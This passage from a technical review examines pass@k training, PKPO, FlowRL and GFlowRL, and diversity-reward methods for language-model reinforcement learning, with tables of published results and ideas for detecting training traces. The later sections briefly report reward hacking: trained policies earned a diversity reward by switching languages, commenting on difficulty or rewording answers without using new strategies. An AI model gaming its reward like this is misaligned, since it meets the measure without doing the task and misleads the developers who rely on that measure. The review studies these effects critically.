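| 0.01 | 1 | 3.88 | 7.46 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2.92 | 3.83 |
| 0.26 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.004 | under 0.000001 |

With k = 4, pass@k training therefore gives more weight than pass@1 training to prompts with a success rate below about 37%, and less weight to the rest. The multiplier for a prompt with a 10% success rate is 729 times the multiplier for a prompt with a 90% success rate.

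Pass@k does not reward a spread over routes A, B and C in the earlier three-route example because, like the expected reward, it depends only on their total probability. The multiplier is a single number for the whole prompt, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction. If we again treat the policy as a table of probabilities, pass@k training follows the same path as pass@1 training. When the total probability of success reaches 0.90, A accounts for 93% of the correct answers under either objective.

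The difference is how far along the path a run gets. The multiplier for k = 4 falls to only 0.004 by p = 0.90, so a run of fixed length may stop well before p gets that high. At p = 0.70, A accounts for about 87% of the correct answers, up from 77% at the start. Pass@k training can therefore keep more variety on a prompt by leaving it partly unlearned.

### When the model cannot tell which method will work

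Pass@k does reward variety when the policy has to treat several prompts alike. Suppose 60% of problems need method A and 40% need method B, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. Always choosing A maximises pass@1, at 60%, but pass@4 is then also 60%, since more attempts with the wrong method don't help. The best policy for pass@4 chooses A about 53% of the time, which gives a pass@4 of 94% and a pass@1 of 51%.

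Chen and colleagues, whose entropy-bonus runs appeared above, motivate their pass@k training similarly, arguing that a sensible policy would produce k candidates that cover different parts of the solution space. The example shows that this argument applies only when it is uncertain which candidate is right. If A, B and C all work and the model succeeds reliably, pass@k does not reward keeping all three.

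Training on pass@k should also make a model's wrong answers more varied. On a problem that needs method B, every attempt with method A gives a wrong answer, and a policy that alternates between several methods will produce several different wrong answers. A model trained on pass@1 should repeat the same mistake more often.

### From groups of attempts to advantages

The most direct way to train on pass@k is to divide the sampled responses into groups of k, give a group a reward of 1 if any member is correct, and assign the group's advantage to every member. This produces few groups from many samples. Chen and colleagues first improved on it by drawing groups at random from the same pool, and then worked out the average over all possible groups.

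If two of eight responses are correct and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain no correct answer. The mean group reward is therefore 55/70, or 0.786, and its standard deviation is 0.410. Standardising gives a successful group an advantage of +0.52 and a failed group −1.91.

A correct response belongs only to successful groups, so its advantage is +0.52. Each wrong response belongs to 35 groups, of which 25 succeed because of another member and 10 fail, so its average advantage is −0.17. In pass@1 training, the advantage is +1.73 for a correct response and −0.58 for a wrong one.

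The same calculation for other numbers of correct responses gives:

| Correct out of 8 | Pass@1: correct | Pass@1: wrong | Pass@4: correct | Pass@4: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.28 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

When six of the eight answers are correct, every group of four contains a correct answer, so all groups earn the same reward and the update is zero. The same happens with five correct. Pass@1 training still penalises the two wrong answers heavily when six are correct.

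If we add up the absolute advantages in each row, the total peaks at two correct answers out of eight for pass@4 and at four for pass@1. Chen and colleagues describe the same shift for groups of 32, from a peak at 50% success to one at 25%. To find out which feature of the curve matters, they set the advantages on easy prompts to zero, and performance still levelled off, but later. When they instead shrank the advantages gradually as the success rate rose, the training reward kept increasing. They call these conclusions preliminary, but the results suggest that continued training on easy prompts contributes to the stagnation of pass@1 runs.

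Another possible explanation for the gains is that wrong responses share the credit when their group succeeds, which might encourage exploration. Chen and colleagues tested a crude version of this idea by flipping the reward on 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses in ordinary training. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse as more rewards were flipped, so randomly crediting mistakes is evidently not enough to produce the gains.

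### PKPO and advantage shaping

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive a method called PKPO from the pass@k gradient. For n sampled responses, their basic estimator gives each correct response a weight of k/n and each wrong response a weight of k/n times the estimated pass@(k−1) of the other responses. In the example with eight responses, these weights are 0.50 and 0.36, so even a wrong response has a positive weight before the algorithm subtracts a baseline to reduce noise.

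The baseline in their experiments compares each group's best reward with what the best would have been without the response in question. With right-or-wrong rewards, a response therefore earns credit only for groups in which it is the sole success. If two of eight responses are correct, each is the sole success in 20 of the 70 possible groups of four and gets a weight of 0.29, while wrong responses get zero. If six are correct, no group of four has a sole success and the update is zero, as it is for Chen and colleagues.

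The calculation uses only whether responses are correct, so a response can earn credit for being the only success but not for being different. A rare route therefore gains only when the common routes fail. If the two correct responses both take route A, they get the same weights as if one took route A and the other took route C.

The two methods give somewhat different weights for the same samples, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues explain how they are related. They show that an algorithm of this kind can be described by its surrogate reward, a function F(p) of the success rate whose gradient the algorithm follows when it has many samples. To train on a chosen F, a developer can multiply the GRPO advantages by F′(p)√(p(1 − p)), with p estimated from the group. The main cases are:

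- for GRPO, F is 2 arcsin(√p);
- for exact pass@k training, F is pass@k itself, 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- for the method of Chen and colleagues, F is (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k).

Advantage shaping, which modifies the advantages directly, is therefore equivalent to choosing a different reward, though some differences remain when samples are limited. Chen and colleagues' method multiplies the GRPO advantages of correct and wrong responses by the same factor, 0.30 in the example. A direct derivation instead makes a separate estimate for each response of the chance that the other attempts fail. That chance is 0.57 for a correct response, since six of the other seven are wrong, and 0.29 for a wrong one.

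Thrampoulidis and colleagues apply the same analysis to a common heuristic that favours hard prompts by multiplying each update by 1 − p, where p is the success rate. In effect, this adds the term √(p(1 − p)) to the reward. The term is largest at a success rate of 50%, so it discourages complete certainty. They describe it as keeping some probability on wrong responses so that the model continues to explore.

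Every surrogate in this family depends only on the success rate p, so no choice of F can distinguish an even split over A, B and C from a collapse onto A with the same p. Any variety these methods preserve among correct answers must come from slower learning on easy prompts, from uncertainty shared between prompts, or from side effects of the network's shared weights.

In practice, PKPO changes the pass@k curve roughly as intended. Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with different values of k and tested them on the MATH benchmark. All figures are percentages:

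| Model | k in training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 42.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 8 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 48.6 | 56.3 | 61.9 |

Training with a larger k lowers the score by two or three points at a single attempt and raises it by five or six at sixteen, which makes the pass@k curve steeper. For Llama, going from one attempt to sixteen added 13.3 points after training with k = 8, compared with 5.7 after ordinary training. The comparison doesn't include the untrained models, so it can't show whether their curves still cross those of the trained models. In other runs, gradually changing k during training improved both ends of the curve.

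### Does pass@k training remove the deficit?

Chen and colleagues did include the starting model. Their main comparison uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had post-training, so here the reference model is not a base model. ARC-AGI-1 consists of abstract grid puzzles, Enigmata and KORBench test logical reasoning, and AIME 2025 is competition mathematics. The figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Measure | Starting model | After pass@1 training | After pass@k training |
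|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Pass@1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Pass@k | 4.8 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Enigmata | Pass@1 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 17.9 |
| Enigmata | Pass@k | 10.1 | 21.3 | 29.8 |
| KORBench | Pass@1 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 47.7 |
| KORBench | Pass@k | 45.9 | 45.6 | 63.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Pass@1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | Pass@k | 15.8 | 19.1 | 22.4 |

The table does not list k, but Chen and colleagues drew eight samples per question on these tasks, so k was at most 8.

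On ARC-AGI-1, pass@1 training raised accuracy but lowered pass@k from 4.8% to 3.8%. After pass@k training, pass@k was 5.3%. On KORBench, pass@1 training lowered pass@k by only 0.3 points, and pass@k training turned that drop into a large gain. On Enigmata and AIME, there was no drop to reverse. ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest example of erasure in the table, but the drop there was one percentage point on a task that the model nearly always fails.

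The effect of pass@1 training is clearer in a maze task. Chen and colleagues drew 32 samples per maze, so k could be as large as 32. Averaged over eight maze sizes, a model trained on pass@1 scored 13.9% at pass@1 and 14.4% at pass@k. Extra attempts added only half a percentage point, presumably because the model kept giving the same answer. After pass@k training with the closed-form advantages, the scores were 47.7% and 65.0%.

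Training on pass@k doesn't always bring pass@k back to its starting level. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, pass@k on the easier part of the OlymMATH benchmark was 14.4% before training, 4.0% after pass@1 training and 8.8% after pass@k training. Pass@k can't exceed k times pass@1, and the starting model's pass@1 was 1.7%, so k must have been at least 9. On the harder part, pass@k fell from 9.2% to 6.3% with pass@1 training and to 7.7% with pass@k training. On the Enigmata logic puzzles, the same model's pass@k fell from 44.3% to 27.0% with pass@1 training and to 31.0% with pass@k training.

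The result was more favourable for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Pass@1 training lowered its pass@k on both parts of OlymMATH, and pass@k training brought both scores slightly above their starting values. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model in the same experiments had no pass@k deficit on any mathematics benchmark, even after ordinary pass@1 training. Whether pass@1 training leaves a mark evidently depends a good deal on the starting model.

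Developers who care mainly about single answers may follow pass@k training with pass@1 training, as Chen and colleagues did. On Enigmata, this raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 30.8% at pass@1 and 40.6% at pass@k. With Llama-3.2-3B, the second stage raised average pass@1 in mathematics from 5.0% to 5.5% but lowered pass@k from 15.4% to 14.0%, so some of the coverage preserved by pass@k training can be lost before release.

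### What a missing crossover shows

Ordinary GRPO, without a pass@k objective, can also pass the test. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measured pass@k over 1,506 problems from five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows their own method, GGPO, which compares KL-adjusted rewards within a group and periodically refreshes its reference model:

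| k | Base model | GRPO | GRPO's lead | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 | 42.6 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 56.1 | 17.5 | 60.9 |
| 8 | 47.4 | 61.4 | 14.0 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 55.4 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 70.5 |
| 32 | 62.7 | 69.4 | 6.7 | 73.9 |

GRPO beats the base model at every k tested, up to 32, but its lead falls by about 3.6 points with each of the last two doublings of k. If that continued, the curves would cross at around k = 120, well within the range that Yue and colleagues examined. This is only an extrapolation, and the curves might flatten first.

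Some details of the experiment may also have helped GRPO. Training used a weak KL penalty towards the base model, and every response had to finish within 2,048 tokens. If the base model often ran out of tokens or failed to give its answer in the required format, training could raise the whole pass@k curve by fixing those faults without adding mathematical ability. The table comes from a single training seed, so a difference of about a point between methods means little, but GRPO's lead over the base model is much larger.

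Even where the test extends far enough, the average can hide losses. Llama-3.2-3B's average pass@k over four mathematics benchmarks was 10.8% before pass@1 training and 10.9% afterwards, but it gained 9.4 points on AIME 2024 and lost 10.4 on the easier OlymMATH problems. Gains and losses can also cancel out between problems within one benchmark. A more sensitive test would compare success rates on each problem before and after training and count how many fell.

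A missing crossover therefore supports only the conclusion that gains in success at least balanced the losses, up to the largest k tested and on this set of problems. It is weak evidence about variety among correct solutions, because a model can lose whole strategies while its pass@32 stays high. It also doesn't imply that the developer avoided reward training, since plain GRPO showed no crossover in this case. A crossover is more informative, provided that lucky guesses can't explain it and the tester chose the right earlier model for comparison.

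### Traces that pass@k training may leave

In the maze experiments, Chen and colleagues measured the share of distinct answers among wrong responses. The share stayed roughly constant under pass@1 training but rose under pass@k training. This fits the prediction from the example with two indistinguishable kinds of problem. They interpret the increase as exploration when the model isn't confident. That is plausible, but they did not sort the mazes by the model's confidence, so the link to uncertainty is an inference.

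Rising entropy is another measured trace of pass@k training. On the puzzle tasks, entropy fell to a low value with pass@1 training, but with pass@k training it stayed fairly high and began to increase at about step 200. Both runs used clip-higher and neither had an entropy bonus or KL penalty, so the objective is the most likely cause of the difference. Someone who expects reward training to reduce entropy might mistake the pass@k model for one that had little or no reward training. However, failed responses tend to have higher token entropy than successful ones, so part of the increase may come from the variety of the model's mistakes.

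The advantages suggest that pass@k training sharpens the model less on easy prompts than pass@1 training does. Once five of eight responses are correct, pass@4 training stops updating on the prompt, whereas pass@1 training continues until all eight are correct. We would therefore expect a pass@k-trained model to be less certain on problems it usually solves, and to make occasional mistakes there that pass@1 training would have eliminated. Chen and colleagues' experiments don't test this, since they report entropy for the policy as a whole and not by difficulty. Shared weights could weaken the effect, because updates on hard prompts may sharpen the model's answers to easy ones.

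If the inference is right, a tester could look for this trace by sampling a model repeatedly on problems of graded difficulty, without needing token probabilities. A second stage of pass@1 training would probably remove much of it, because that stage would resume the updates on easy prompts.

The behavioural marks also seem to depend on how reliable the rewards are. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, applied pass@k training to problems without an answer key, using the model's own majority answer as the label. With true labels, the standard deviation of response lengths stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens. With majority labels, it started at a similar level but fell to between 400 and 650, and pass@k performance then declined. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to repeatedly reinforcing answers the model already gave consistently. Two developers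 could therefore use the same pass@k objective and produce models with quite different marks.

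## Sampling in proportion to reward

Pass@k and expected reward both depend only on the total probability of success, so neither distinguishes between routes A, B and C. In distribution matching, the developer defines in advance how likely each response should be, given its reward, and trains the policy to match. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to long mathematical reasoning, and *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method. With a suitable target, the three routes would keep their original proportions. But the ratio of trained to reference probability would then follow the reward, so the method could hide narrowing while making the reward itself easier to infer.

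### The target distribution

FlowRL builds on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which researchers have also used to design molecules. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its non-negative score. In FlowRL, the object is a response and each step adds a token.

The simplest score is exp(γr), where r is the reward and γ controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. Zhu and colleagues call this coefficient β, but it multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formula for the KL optimum. "In proportion to reward" is a loose description, because the score grows exponentially with reward. At γ = 2, a correct response with reward 1 scores 7.4 and a wrong one with reward 0 scores 1.

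FlowRL's final version also multiplies the score by the reference model's probability a(y), which serves as a prior. In the three-route example at γ = 2, the scores are:

| Response | Reference probability | Score without the prior | Score with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.20 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| Route B | 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| Route C | 0.01 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| Wrong answers | 0.74 in total | 1 each | 0.74 in total |

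Dividing each score by the sum of all scores, Z, turns it into a probability. A, B and C become equally likely if the scores omit the prior. Including the prior makes Z 2.66 and the target distribution exactly the KL optimum for β = 0.5, so A:B:C stays at 20:5:1.

Without the prior, wrong answers can take up most of the target distribution, as they do with an entropy bonus on whole responses. Even at γ = 15, the value Zhu and colleagues use, three correct responses would get only about 1% of the probability against a billion wrong ones. With the prior, the wrong answers' effect on the target depends only on their total probability under the reference model.

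### The trajectory-balance loss

Adding up the scores of all possible responses is impossible in practice, so FlowRL trains a small network to estimate log Z for each prompt. If q(y) is the policy's probability for a response, the policy matches the target when Z·q(y) = a(y)·exp(γr(y)) for every y. The trajectory-balance loss, which comes from work on GFlowNets, penalises the squared mismatch in logarithms:

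loss = (log Z + log q(y) − log a(y) − γr(y))²

This loss can correct a drift between equally rewarded routes. Suppose the policy in the example has moved to probabilities of 0.65 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.01 for C, with 0.28 on wrong answers. At γ = 2, the term inside the brackets is +0.16 for A, −0.84 for B and −1.02 for C. The update therefore lowers A's probability when the policy samples A, and raises B's or C's when it samples that route. Ordinary GRPO would give all three the same advantage. Like a KL penalty, though, the correction can do little for a route that the policy has almost stopped sampling.

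Zhu and colleagues prove that, when the responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of this loss is proportional to the gradient of the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target. Minimising that divergence is again the KL-penalised problem, and *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives the trajectory-balance loss directly from that problem's optimum. FlowRL therefore has a different aim from reward training without a penalty, but its theoretical target isn't new.

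### Adapting the loss to long responses

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient can grow with length. Zhu and colleagues trained on responses of up to 8,192 tokens and found that the basic loss was unstable. They therefore divided both log-probabilities by the response length L:

FlowRL loss = w · (log Z + (1/L) log q(y) − (1/L) log a(y) − γr̂(y))²

Here r̂ is the reward normalised within the group, the same quantity as GRPO's advantage. The weight w is an importance-sampling correction. Training reuses each batch for several updates, so the policy moves away from the one that generated the responses. The weight is the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability at sampling time, clipped to stay close to 1. Without this correction, average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

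### Replacing the learned normalising term

Liu and colleagues argue that the network for log Z is poorly suited to this kind of training because it has to learn from scratch in a few hundred steps, while the policy starts from a pretrained model and needs only small changes. To test whether the network learned anything useful, they replaced its output with random noise of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy with the noise was 36.2%, slightly above FlowRL's 35.6%.

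This result is not very surprising, because when responses come from the current policy, a term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the average update. The cancellation is only approximate when the loss is divided by length. Noise in log Z therefore mainly adds variance, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is small next to the reward term γr̂, whose standard deviation within a group is 15. The experiment shows that FlowRL's learned term wasn't helping the policy, but not whether the policy had come close to the target.

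Kim and colleagues change the loss so that the reference is the policy that generated the current batch. They show that the learned term log Z, divided by γ, then approximates the model's accuracy on each prompt. They use this estimate to choose prompts with a success rate near 50%.

GFlowRL removes the network. For each sampled response, it computes the value of log Z that would make the loss zero, then averages these values over the group. It also clips the mismatch so an extreme response can't dominate an update. Liu and colleagues found that the gradient norm exceeded a million at 55 of 421 steps in the public log of a FlowRL run, but never rose above 6.2 for GRPO or GFlowRL. FlowRL also failed to converge when they trained models to write adversarial prompts, and when they trained two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. GFlowRL trained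 stably in all these cases.

Clipping seems to matter more than the new estimate. GFlowRL averaged 40.9% on the mathematics benchmarks with clipping and 37.0% without it, so clipping accounts for 3.9 points of its 5.3-point lead over FlowRL.

### Accuracy and judged diversity

The main comparisons use Qwen2.5 base models for mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model for code. The mathematics columns give average accuracy over six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. PPO is an older reward-training algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network. The first four score columns are percentages, and the diversity score runs from 1 to 5:

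| Method | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B | LiveCodeBench accuracy | LiveCodeBench pass@16 | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | – |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 54.5 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 52.3 | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 56.3 | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 | 38.6 | 58.1 | 3.93 |

FlowRL has a higher average than GRPO and PPO in every accuracy column, but it doesn't score higher on every benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter FlowRL model scored 54.5% on the AMC 2023 competition, ten points below GRPO. Nearly all the PPO, GRPO and FlowRL accuracies in *GFlowRL* are identical to those in *FlowRL*, so Liu and colleagues presumably reused them. For GFlowRL, they used 16 responses per prompt instead of 8 and a different sampling temperature at test time, which might explain part of its lead.

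Kim and colleagues ran FlowRL themselves and got a less favourable result. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, FlowRL averaged 27.1% across five mathematics benchmarks, against GRPO's 29.1%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, it averaged 36.5% against 37.2%. They were promoting a rival method and limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which may have hurt FlowRL. Still, its accuracy advantage over GRPO evidently depends on the setup.

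A language model from OpenAI scored diversity by reading 16 solutions to each AIME problem. A score of 1 means that at least 14 of them used essentially the same approach, and a score of 5 means that no approach appeared more than three times. The scores in the table are Liu and colleagues' averages over five rounds of judging. The gap between GFlowRL and GRPO is much larger than the variation between rounds, so the judge was probably responding to a real difference. Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of test and found that FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, their most diverse baseline.

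The difference may not lie in correct solutions. The judge was instructed to assess the variety of *attempted* approaches, and even the 32-billion-parameter FlowRL model fails in more than three quarters of its AIME attempts, so most of the text the judge compared must have come from failed solutions. Neither paper scored the starting model, so we can't tell whether FlowRL preserved, reduced or increased its variety.

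The coding results show no comparable difference in variety. Going from one attempt to sixteen added 19.6 points for GRPO, 18.8 for FlowRL and 19.4 for GFlowRL, compared with 18.8 for the starting model. This is a crude measure, because a more accurate model has less room to gain, but it gives no sign that FlowRL's extra attempts were more varied. None of the methods shows a crossover by k = 16.

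Judged scores are also hard to compare between papers. *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 16 solutions per AIME problem with a different judge, rubric and set of models, and its GRPO model got 3.93. In the table, GFlowRL has that same score and GRPO has 1.21, so a tester couldn't take a score of 3.93 as evidence for either training method.

### Reading the reward from the log-ratio

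Suppose that a policy reached the target with the prior and without length normalisation. Rearranging the formula gives

log(q(y)/a(y)) = γr(y) − log Z

The left-hand side is the log-ratio of trained to reference probability. Log Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, so the log-ratios of two responses differ by γ times the difference in their rewards. In the example at γ = 2, the log-ratio is 1.02 for each of A, B and C and −0.98 for a wrong answer. If the developer had quietly given route B a reward of 0.95, its log-ratio would be 0.1 lower than A's. A tester with both models' probabilities could therefore recover the reward on each prompt, up to an unknown scale and offset.

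Rewards are harder to infer from a narrowed model's log-ratios. In the earlier simulation of ordinary reward training, where nearly all of the gain went to A, the log-ratios at 90% success are about 1.4 for A, 0 for B and C, and −2.0 for wrong answers. Someone who took these as rewards would conclude that the developer had preferred A, when A was only more common at the start. Training that preserves the proportions of A, B and C removes this distortion.

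The log-ratio would show that training had selected for correctness, but not that the developer had used reinforcement learning. The developer could instead have sampled many answers from the base model, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest by imitation. In the ideal case, this produces Dymetman's filtered model, where all correct answers to a prompt also share one log-ratio.

Kim and colleagues' version would probably blur the trace further. Its reference is always the most recent policy, so drift can accumulate as it does with reference resets.

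### The effect of length normalisation

FlowRL's actual loss gives a different relationship. Setting the term in brackets to zero and solving for the log-ratio gives

log(q(y)/a(y)) = L · (γr̂(y) − log Z)

The log-ratio is now proportional to length. For the policy's probabilities to sum to 1, the bracket must be positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones. The target therefore favours longer responses when they are correct and penalises them more when they are wrong. This preference is separate from the causes of length growth under ordinary RLVR.

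It also means that the prior no longer guarantees the original proportions. With γ = 15, the target gives wrong answers almost no probability, so we can work out how the three routes would share the total. Only their relative lengths matter:

| Lengths of A, B and C in tokens | A | B | C | Entropy among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 500, 1,000, 1,500 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 1.01 |
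| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

If the rare routes are longer, the ratio A:B:C changes from 20:5:1 to about 3:2:1, and the target is more varied than the base model. If the common route is longer, the target is less varied. A tester could look for this pattern by dividing each log-ratio by the response's length. Correct answers to the same prompt should then have the same value, whereas under the original loss they would have the same value without the division.

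Length normalisation also weakens the pull towards the reference model. Liu and colleagues note that when all responses have the same length, the target is a KL optimum with γ replaced by Lγ. For 1,000 tokens, γ = 15 and a group that is half correct, this corresponds to a KL penalty of about β = 0.00003. Moving all of C's probability to A would incur a penalty of about a millionth of a unit of reward. So although the exact optimum preserves the proportions at equal lengths, the loss does little to enforce them during training. The higher diversity scores may have some other cause, and neither paper tests this by comparing its method with GRPO under a KL penalty of matching strength.

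There is some direct evidence that FlowRL misses its target in short runs. Liu and colleagues built an artificial target with three separate peaks in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, GRPO had collapsed onto one peak and FlowRL's samples were close to uniform, while GFlowRL came closer to covering all three peaks. This setting is far simpler than a language model, but the number of steps is realistic.

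These predictions about the log-ratio are all derived from the losses, and neither *FlowRL* nor *GFlowRL* reports measuring the log-ratio against reward or length. Liu and colleagues derive the length dependence for their own method but call it mild because response lengths vary only modestly within a group. They give no figures for that variation.

The closest measurement comes from *PowerFlow*, in which Chen and colleagues trained a model without an outside reward. Their target raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. Without a length correction, training toward this target quickly made responses very short. Their corrected loss divides the entire mismatch by length, so length affects all responses in the same way and does not multiply the reward. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correction reversed the target's ordering of about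 9% of response pairs. FlowRL leaves its reward term undivided, so its distortion could be larger or smaller.

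## Rewards for being different and the signatures they leave

None of the methods so far depends on whether two correct answers solve a problem in the same way. A diversity reward gives extra credit to responses that differ from the others in their group. This usually raises the chosen measure of difference, but in the most careful test so far, the trained models still used fewer solution strategies than their base models. Responses that vary in wording but use few strategies may therefore be a mark of this kind of training.

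### Four ways to compute the reward

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Darling, a method that uses a trained classifier to detect whether two responses mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses in its group that the classifier labels as different from it. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", each of them has a diversity of 2/3 and the other two have a diversity of 1. Darling multiplies diversity by the quality reward, so a wrong answer to a mathematics problem still earns nothing.

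*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, which adds a diversity bonus to the reward for correctness. Only correct responses can earn the bonus, which can be based on either textual or equation diversity. Textual diversity is the average of 1 − BLEU between a response and each of the others in its group, where BLEU is a standard score for the overlap of short word sequences. Equation diversity is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response in the group.

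*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents DQO, which measures diversity using embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from texts so that similar meanings are close together. The similarities between all pairs of responses form a matrix whose determinant equals the squared volume that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it falls from 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.9. In the practical version, Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry to keep the logarithm of the determinant within bounds. Each response's diversity reward is the amount that including it raises this logarithm.

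*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from embeddings. It scores each response as −log(1 + m), where m is the response's average similarity to the rest of the group, and defines the group's diversity as the mean of these scores. A response's bonus is the group's diversity with that response minus the diversity without it, and a multiple of this bonus goes directly into the advantage.

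Suppose a group of eight contains four correct answers by route A, one correct answer by route B and three wrong answers that resemble nothing else. If each measure treats the four A answers as identical and all other pairs as completely different, the credit before any scaling is:

| Method | Each A answer | The B answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darling (total reward) | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
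| DIVER, textual (bonus) | 0.57 | 1 | none |
| DQO (bonus) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SetPO (bonus) | −0.055 | +0.053 | +0.053 |

All four methods favour the rare route. For a policy that is always correct, Darling's expected reward is 1 minus the sum of the squared route probabilities. In the three-route example, this is 0 if the policy always takes route A, 0.37 if it keeps the base model's proportions and 0.67 if it splits evenly across the routes. So if the classifier recognised routes perfectly, Darling would push the policy to be more varied than the base model, and that extra variety would also be a mark of reward optimisation.

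When all eight answers to a prompt are correct, ordinary GRPO stops learning from that prompt. In DIVER, the answers' diversity bonuses still differ, and GRPO's normalisation divides these differences by the standard deviation. This scales them up to the size of a normal advantage, however small the developer made the bonus. Training therefore optimises only the diversity measure on problems that the model has already mastered. We expect any side effects of the bonus to be strongest on these problems, but Hu and colleagues don't report a test of this.

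They also give a theorem that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The theorem can't hold for the reward they implement. Over a whole response, the bonus adds up to the diversity of the finished text, so two correct responses that used to earn the same reward now earn different ones. The bonus has to change which policies are optimal if it is to prevent narrowing.

### Earning the reward without a new strategy

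The table assumes that the measure gives the four A answers a similarity of 1 to each other. Suppose instead that rewording one of them lowers its textual similarity to the other three to 0.3. Its diversity rises from 0.57 to 0.87, and this increase is 70% of what it would gain by switching to an entirely new route. Rewording is also safer, because a new route might fail and earn nothing.

Experiments have found cruder shortcuts. When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all responses, including wrong ones, responses grew much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but didn't restore accuracy. In the Darling experiments, Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response. On mathematics problems, the policy often earned this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the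 problem was. Chen and colleagues saw reward hacking when they combined DQO with a simple right-or-wrong reward, so they used a learned reward model even for mathematics. DQO's bonus for wrong answers might have contributed to the hacking.

A diversity measure can also be highest for the wrong set of answers, even when nobody games it. Suppose eight answers can each sit at 0, ½ or 1 on a line. Placing four at each end gives an average distance between pairs of 0.57, while spreading them 3, 2 and 3 gives only 0.54. Average distance can therefore favour two far-apart clusters over a more even spread. Chen and colleagues showed this by training a model to recommend a city to visit. With the reward alone it kept naming one city, and with an average-distance bonus two cities dominated. A bonus based on the determinant produced the widest range. The determinant fixes the clustering problem, but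 it will respond to wording if the embeddings do.

### What the developers' own measures show

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models with Darling on 10,000 prompts from real users, using a reward model to score quality. They then tested them on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts. "Answers" below is the number of semantically different answers per prompt, and "sequences" is the percentage of distinct four-word sequences:

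| Model | 8B answers | 8B sequences | 70B answers | 70B sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 93.9 | 2.95 | 91.7 |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8 | 2.31 | 94.6 |
| Darling | 5.49 | 96.0 | 4.26 | 95.3 |

By this count, Darling removes the narrowing completely, and at 70 billion parameters it scores well above the starting model. But its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the benchmark comes close to measuring the training reward. The result also depended on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When the 8B run kept it, the number of different answers was only 3.35.

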